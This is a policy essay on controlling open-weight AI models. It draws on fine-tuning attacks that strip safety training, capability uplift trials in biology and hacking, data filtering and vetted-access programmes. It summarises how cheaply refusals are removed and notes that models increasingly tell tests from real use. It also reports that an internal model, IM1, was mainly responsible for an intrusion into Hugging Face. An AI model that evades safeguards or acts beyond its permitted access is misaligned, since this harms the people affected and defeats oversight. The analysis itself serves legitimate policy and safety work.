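In a smaller trial, larger models were no more resistant. Hossain and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct on only 64 examples, trying 30 settings for each. Qwen scored 0.86 and Llama 0.93, each higher than a related model with 8 billion weights had scored under a similar method.

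Removing a model's safety training has been cheap for years. Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a case in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, through the company's own fine-tuning service.

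*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses that last case to argue that restricting the publication of weights is misdirected, because fine-tuning can weaken any model whose provider offers it, hosted or not. Hosted models do have this weakness, but their providers can inspect the training data, test the altered model before the customer uses it, and delete it afterwards. Some customers will still get past those checks, as some people get past the FBI's, but with an open-weight model no one is in a position to carry them out.

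#### What the harmfulness scores leave out

A high score means that a model answers willingly and convincingly, not that its instructions would work. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve a model's abilities, one form of tampering made an 8-billion-weight Qwen model answer almost anything, but cut its exam score from 59 to 18 percent. Analysts at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, say that removing refusals from the largest models has uncertain results and often damages them.

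The experiments do little to settle that point. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest model in *TamperBench*, and retraining a model of that size needs far more hardware. "Anyone with modest resources" therefore accurately describes who can change a small or medium-sized model. For the largest models, it is safer to assume that the work would take a company or a government laboratory, at least until hardware gets cheaper or smaller models become as capable.

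The tests also covered only safeguards that rely on refusal. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less.

#### Whether built-in defences last

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. Hossain and colleagues included five models with such defences among their 21, then applied seven defences to three other models. None withstood the full set of methods while leaving the model useful. One defence, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's exam score from 45 percent to about 18 percent, a loss few developers would accept.

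*A Few Steps Further* (2026) found that defences against harmful training eroded as training continued. It tested six defences on four open-weight chat models, training the models on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the set, with 72 runs on defended models. A defence that looks strong after a short test may therefore fail with more training.

Some claims about how well defences resist retraining have been over-optimistic. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and found that inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for several hundred steps. Independent tests therefore deserve more trust than the inventors' own.

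Defences look more useful against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, the defence CRL reduced a Llama model's average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26, though it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Booster cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the training was short and 2 percent of the data was harmful.

#### Harmless fine-tuning

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Three medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, had become less safe, while another, UltraMedical, had consistently improved. The three families probably became less safe because medical training rewards a model for answering, which works against its earlier training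 to refuse.

The language used for fine-tuning also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how often several models complied with harmful requests after a single pass of harmless training in different languages. The rate changed substantially in some cases, and the size of the change depended on the model and the language. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only in English could miss such changes.

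The largest change in these studies was in models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate at which three models complied with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87 percent. The researchers had specially selected those recordings, so an ordinary user should not expect an increase that large. Even so, someone who finds no harmful content in the training data cannot assume the resulting model is safe.

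Han and Takahashi looked instead at models that strangers had already fine-tuned and published. They ran 15 public tests on eight variants of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B and compared them with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The variants scored an average of 4.9 points lower on a 100-point safety scale. That average includes Meta's own raw model, from before the instruction training, and without it the loss is about 3 points. The spread, from a 14-point loss to a 6-point gain, is more informative than the average. A variant whose maker had deliberately removed refusals lost only 1.9 points, while one apparently made for writing code lost 3.1.

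A model's name or stated purpose is a poor guide to how far its safety has drifted. In a second family, based on Qwen3-1.7B, Han and Takahashi found no average loss of safety. They chose well-documented variants and included some that were deliberately unsafe, so their averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. Still, ordinary fine-tuning makes a model's safety unpredictable, and in many cases worse.

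Damage from fine-tuning is usually measurable and sometimes repairable. According to *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for this purpose, the developer who did the fine-tuning is best placed to measure and repair it. Nobody knows how well the same repairs work on a model from a stranger with no training records, and a hospital using such a model would look for damage only if it suspected a problem.

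#### Abilities that grow after the test

Screening a model also involves estimating what it can do, and that estimate goes out of date too. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work through a problem. Someone who has the weights can apply a technique invented after the model was tested. A person's skills also grow after vetting, but an employer generally knows what its staff are working on.

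The original test may be wrong even at the time it is run. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, so they keep watching them after they start work. A developer cannot monitor a model this way once its weights are published.

### A developer within the state's reach

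Commerce could send its June 2026 letter to Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company. Every licence depends on the state being able to fine or imprison whoever ignores it. American officials have no such power over the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, and the case of Kimi K3 shows how much that matters.

Beijing-based Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes jointly tested its hacking abilities, and they published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The other is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly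 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the 76 percent figure is the average for several unnamed models. Kimi K3 was far behind them but better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. The institutes concluded from the one completed network attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

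The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. The American models also ran without their safeguards, so the public could not have got the same results from them.

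Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, even though nobody had retrained it, so how long its refusals would survive retraining matters little in this area. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment. TechInformed reports that the licence lets other companies run the model on their own equipment. British and American officials already knew roughly what the model could do, but they had received no application for approval that they could refuse.

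The United States cannot block publication, but it has some indirect means of control. It can restrict the chips that Chinese developers buy, regulate American websites and hosting companies, and prosecute users on its own territory. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far in hacking. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, American providers could slow them somewhat by limiting bulk use.

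China has full authority over Moonshot. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Moonshot has since shown some restraint of its own, saying on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Other governments could not have required this change, and it does not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation.

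Retraining also means that the developer may not be the last source of a model's abilities. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries. A Chinese model could be hosted on an American website, given new abilities by a programmer in Brazil and run on a server in Kenya. Each government would have authority over one part of that chain, and it would be hard to say who was responsible for any harm.

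States have lost track of human experts abroad too. The Dutch authorities could do little about A. Q. Khan after he went home to Pakistan, but they could have limited what he saw during his years in the Netherlands. The United States never had a comparable period when it could limit what Kimi K3 learned.

### The assumptions side by side

In the table, "weakens" means that a control can still reach some of the people or companies involved.

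| Assumption | Controls that rely on it | Verdict for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The holder is one identifiable person with a nationality | Deemed-export licences; vetting of foreign students | Fails. Users have nationalities, but the developer does not know who they are |
| Holders are few and teaching is slow | Controls on training and travel; grants to weapons scientists | Fails for copying. Users still need time and skill to act on the answers |
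| The holder can be watched and access withdrawn | Technology control plans; reliability programmes; suspensions | Fails for private copies. Weakens for very large models, which most users must rent |
| The holder fears punishment | Criminal penalties; loss of a licence or certificate | Fails for the model. Holds for most users, but weakens for those who no longer need an accomplice |
| What was true at screening stays roughly true | Security risk assessments; background investigations; tests before release | Fails once someone retrains the model. Holds for refusals and other behaviour only while a copy is unaltered |
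| The source lies within the state's jurisdiction | Export licences; is-informed letters | Fails for foreign developers. Holds for domestic developers, hosting companies and users |

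## Whether models supply the hands-on knowledge that text leaves out

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but users still have to carry out its instructions. That step protects the public only if dangerous work depends on tacit knowledge that a model can't supply. Controls on people, such as licensing a visiting engineer or paying a weapons scientist to stay at home, also make most sense when those people have knowledge that isn't recorded in any file.

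### What nuclear designers could not write down

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons, because making them depends partly on tacit knowledge. Textbook physics would survive a long period of disarmament, but the designers' skill would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work. Their full academic article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the histories of other countries' programmes.

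At first, the Los Alamos physicists thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner had advised against joining the laboratory because the design work would be too easy. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

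In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy the bomb from these documents, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists, some of whom had worked on the original, also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

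Missing skill doesn't account for all of the four years, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a case without that complication. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, and their first two tests still failed. But they were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so missing skill may not fully explain those failures either.

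By the 1990s weapons designers had simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs could not replace human judgement. Dennis estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer.

A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't make a bomb impossible for newcomers. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis thinks a programme without tacit knowledge would fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably wouldn't stop. Dennis also points out that equipment can replace human skill. The standard method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. An AI model might similarly reduce the need for other laboratory skills.

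### Why bioweapons programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a weapons-proliferation scholar at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about biology. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she adds that secrecy makes the problem worse, because people in a hidden programme cannot freely share what they know. Her 2014 book compares five programmes: the large American and Soviet ones, and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed participants in the two large programmes and spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the Soviet one.

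Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe the book's evidence in their review, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. The American and Soviet programmes both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites. Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble after moving operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Published articles also leave out a lot. One team took ten years to prepare a bird flu experiment and four more to carry it out, then described it in an eight-page article.

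Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but they pass it on only through direct contact. The second kind is too unconscious or too complex to explain, so learners need to spend a long time working alongside someone who has it.

Her cases are at least as much evidence about organisation as about skill. The American programme, for example, was poorly coordinated and had low priority, which would have hampered it however good its scientists were. The Soviet Union was inefficient but still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The history is therefore more reassuring about small, secret groups than about determined states.

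In a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI does not remove the barrier because new tools require new expertise. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity research group SecureBio, think the barrier was always lower than this suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object to treating every laboratory skill as equally hard. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months, and only diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They base these figures on their own laboratory experience rather than measurement, though American universities did award about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

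A chatbot could plausibly supply Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's first kind of knowledge. An experienced colleague may never have written down why a particular experiment fails, but can explain it when asked. A model trained on enough papers, manuals and forum posts might be able to explain it too. A chatbot is much less likely to teach the second kind of knowledge through text.

### Models and virologists on the same questions

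The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures this sort of troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and leave out explicitly hazardous material. The version in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. The image questions are probably as close as a written test can come to testing whether someone can look at a sample and see that something is wrong.

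Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no help from colleagues or AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model of the time outscored 94 percent of the experts, even in their own specialities.

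A high score by a model does not show that a beginner can get the same help from it. Zhang and colleagues tested that with novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. On the virology test, novices with models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27.7 percent. With only the internet, novices scored 5.1 percent. Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 times seems to be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the percentages.)

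Only ten people answered the written questions, switching between working with and without models, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than novices without them. Everyone had received the key published paper for that task, which suggests that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding and combining information. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

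### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial gave a much less dramatic result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a chatbot.

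The main measure was how many people completed three tasks, done with a harmless virus, that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but later calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for those models and users.

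The participants with models did somewhat better at growing human cells, one of the three tasks. About 69 percent of them succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet-only group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Experts had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, skills that scientists usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without one. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, so some of what counts as tacit knowledge may be easier to show than to write.

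#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Low completion rates could mean that the novices had good instructions but couldn't carry them out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They looked at a task that required participants to choose the right materials and method at a computer, then do the work by hand.

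In the model group, only 29 people made choices in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original analysis compared those 12 with the 56 people who had requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of 21 percent and suggested a lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them.

That comparison probably overstates the novices' manual skill slightly, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful workers. Still, it shows that bad advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, but they tested only the models' advice and did not run a new laboratory trial with novices.

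### Government and company studies

AISI has reported larger benefits than Hong and colleagues found. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also found that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts in troubleshooting experiments, and that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The last finding is the weakest evidence that models help, since a few of Hong and colleagues' novices also succeeded without one.

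In one of the most recent studies, Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with minimal training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and others a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. They sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Nobody tried to carry out a plan, and a real attacker would still have to obtain radioactive material.

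Earlier studies show that such results can quickly go out of date. Gupta and colleagues note that RAND, an American research organisation, compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant benefit from models available in the summer of 2023. Zhang and colleagues write that by 2025, Anthropic's internal trials found that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave notable help with planning how to acquire a bioweapon. This finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. However, company trials of this kind have had as few as eight to ten participants.

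| Study | Models tested | Task | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Virology troubleshooting questions | 27.7% correct | 5.1% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Three linked laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed | 6.6% completed |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Growing human cells | 68.8% completed | 55.3% completed |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased model, 2026 | Written attack plans | Better for radiological attacks | No confirmed difference for the other three |

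### Two ways to read the results

One reading is that hands-on laboratory work is still the barrier. Models improved the novices' answers far more than their experiments, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos, starts from the view that untrained people often lack skill rather than knowledge. Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be in reality by providing the laboratory, equipment and ingredients and splitting the work into separate tasks. Someone working in secret would have to find the facilities and supplies and organize the work without that help. On this reading, controls on materials and hands-on training keep most of their value.

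The other reading is that models already do much of what a knowledgeable colleague used to do, and that the 2025 trial tested them just before they became good at it. Supporters can point to the virology scores, AISI's findings and the bad advice in the chat logs. They can also object that the trial used novices, whereas A. Q. Khan, for example, was a trained metallurgist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with the cell-growing task, but very few of their participants had much experience.

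Repeating the laboratory trial with late-2026 models would do most to decide between the readings, especially with a third group that could consult an experienced scientist. Hong and colleagues had no such group, so their trial cannot show how close a model comes to replacing a teacher. If people with a model finished about as often as people with a scientist on call, and far more often than people with only the internet, the second reading would be right. If people with a model received correct advice and still failed as often as the internet group, the problem would be their manual skill. The trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5 to 10 percent.

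Until someone runs it, the second reading looks more likely for troubleshooting, and the first for physical work and materials. Controls on materials are worth keeping either way, since advice does not provide a pathogen or a laboratory. Controls on teachers lose more of their value, because a licence that stops an expert from explaining a failed experiment achieves little if a downloaded model can explain it as well. If the best open-weight models trail hosted models by only three to eight months, they have probably overtaken the hosted models of mid-2025 in general ability, although estimates of that lag don't measure laboratory advice.

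Newer models may also weaken the physical barrier. In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which an AI system designs the experiments and people do the handling. Laboratory robots might eventually do the handling too, which would move the skill into equipment, as happened with DNA copying.

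### Hacking needs no laboratory

Computer hacking requires almost no physical materials, lab equipment or manual skill, and much of what experienced hackers know ends up in code and written reports that a model can learn from. A model can also practise, because a program that fails usually produces an error message within seconds. An AI agent can read the message, change the code and try again without human help. In the Boston-area trial, by contrast, participants waited up to a day to learn whether they had assembled their DNA correctly.

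A model can therefore take over much more of a hacking expert's work than of a microbiologist's. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack in July 2026 without needing a trained novice. Even if a new laboratory trial showed that beginners still can't make a virus, that wouldn't make hacking less of a concern, because attackers there aren't slowed by a shortage of people with hands-on skills.

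## What can be controlled before weights are published

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can treat the model much as officials treat people with dangerous knowledge. The developer can examine the model, keep knowledge of a subject out of it, choose who may use it and guard the weights. After publication, the developer can do none of this to other people's copies.

### Testing the worst version of a model

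Officials can learn something about a weapons technician from a suitability interview because the person they interview is the person who will do the job. Other people can modify a model once its weights are published, so the developer has to judge every version they might make. The closest equivalent to the interview is for the developer to build the most dangerous version it can and test that.

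Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, while preserving its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles, mostly from security competitions.

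OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its hosted model o3. The company had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models but fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The hacking training made little difference, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High for biology, chemistry or hacking.

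Testing a retrained model gives much better evidence than counting how often the unaltered model refuses, which is what developers had usually reported for open-weight models. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so a later attacker might elicit more capability from the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although the biosecurity group SecureBio helped with further tests and found that the retrained model performed about as well as o3.

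Nobody retrained the other open-weight models used for comparison, so gpt-oss may have added even less to what the public already had than the scores suggest. But if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one published, a series of small increases in risk could lead to the release of a dangerous model without any single release failing the test. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

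### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can withhold a dangerous subject from a model by filtering it out of the training data, much as an employer can withhold a drawing from an engineer. Filtering is meant to keep the knowledge out of the weights, whereas training the model to refuse leaves it there.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion word fragments. Their filter searched every document for terms connected with biological threats. The strictest version removed every document it flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The filtered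 models did no better than chance on some kinds of question about biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million word fragments. That was more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

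Running ten thousand steps is inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with a suitable set of papers and the skill to use it could undo this filter for less than $100. In their experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. This made the largest model, with 3 billion weights, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Fine-tuning it on the removed sequences restored this ability at a cost of at most about $80.

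How well a filter holds up therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker can get the data it removed. An international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data in AI training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Such limits would restrict access to data as locks restrict access to stored pathogens, and would help most with data that laboratories have not yet published.

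Better filters may also increase the work an attacker must do. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model performed about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a model away from medical text at intervals while it was still learning everything else. An attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the medical knowledge as with filtering alone.

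Those models had at most 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many. The only result here from a large commercial model is discouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues then found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without the same reduction, so a partial reduction of this kind apparently removes very little of a model's ability in biology.

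Even a thorough filter fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a summary of the relevant paper with each question, and the models answered well. An AI agent that can search the web could find the paper itself. A second safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, stopped models from using the supplied information until the researchers also fine-tuned them. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, since a novice may need help to understand the paper or to work out why an experiment failed.

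Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs it to know virology. Bengio and colleagues add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filters make mistakes, cost money and can lower the quality of the training data. Filtering is probably a poor defence against hacking, because attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it.

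### Verified users in place of licensed individuals

Anthropic and OpenAI now approve users of some hosted models, much as the Commerce Department licenses foreign employees to see controlled technology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so approval changes which safeguards apply to a customer. OpenAI divides its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, into two levels.

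| Programme | Who can get access | What approval brings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised hacking models |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations with a research purpose | Use of its main models for approved biology work |
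| Anthropic, cyber verification | Security teams | Mythos 5.2 and other models for cyberdefence |
| Anthropic, life sciences verification | Life-science researchers | Mythos 5.2 for biology |

The checks resemble those on people. Individuals in OpenAI's cyber programme must show government identification and, since 1 September 2026, log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For biology, OpenAI relies more on the institution, as the select-agent programme does. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks customers to name someone responsible for insider threats, review who has access and run background checks "where appropriate". Customers must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic built its life-sciences programme with the US government, and Anthropic's *Made with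 Fable 5.1* said Mythos 5.1 would at first go only to American organisations.

These programmes are stronger than an export licence in one respect. Commerce seldom checked what licence holders did, whereas a provider can monitor its own service and cut off a customer the same day. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos sessions for 30 days so it can look for misuse.

Restrictions on who can use a model can still fail. In April 2026 Anthropic offered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted that this was a much narrower group than OpenAI planned to admit to its own programme. Even so, a handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized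 Users* (2026). Identity checks also reveal little about intentions, and an approved user can pass answers to someone else. A model's capabilities can also be copied through distillation. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and it has blocked one well-known technique.

Staged release starts with a small group of users and admits more over time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level hacking ability to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. But it planned to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers. A developer can pause the release at any stage, as long as the weights are still on its own servers.

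### Guarding the weights and vetting the staff

These controls all depend on nobody stealing the weights before release. Personnel reliability programmes suit this problem with little change, because the people who can access unreleased weights are known employees whom a manager can observe and suspend.

A laboratory could vet staff according to their jobs, as nuclear programs do. An engineer who can copy all the model's weights would hold a critical position, with a background check and continuing review, while a colleague who only sends the model questions would need less vetting. Any transfer of weights could require approval from two people, just as nuclear work requires two people to be present. Staff would need a trusted way to report concerns about a colleague, and managers would need the power to suspend access briefly without proving misconduct.

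Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than the bacteria at Fort Detrick were, because a server can record every attempt to read a file and limit how much data leaves the building, while an inventory of vials can miss a small theft. But stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them on suitable hardware, whereas a thief has to grow stolen bacteria first.

The evidence for vetting staff comes from nuclear and pathogen work, and it has weaknesses. Nobody has shown that screening predicts who will steal, and the warnings about Bruce Ivins never reached anyone who acted on them. Access limits and two-person approval are therefore safer to rely on than interviews, because they also work against a thief whom nobody suspects.

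Unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI model can log in to computer systems. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), OpenAI's investigation found that IM1, a research model for internal use only, was mainly responsible for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. A laboratory therefore has to restrict the passwords and network connections of its unreleased models as well as those of its staff.

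### Government review and tiers of release

At the beginning of June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, the White House published an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, developers can voluntarily show "covered models" to the US government before any other trusted partner gets them. The threshold for which models are covered is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, where published law sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models. A secret threshold may keep adversaries from learning what worries the government, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies alike.

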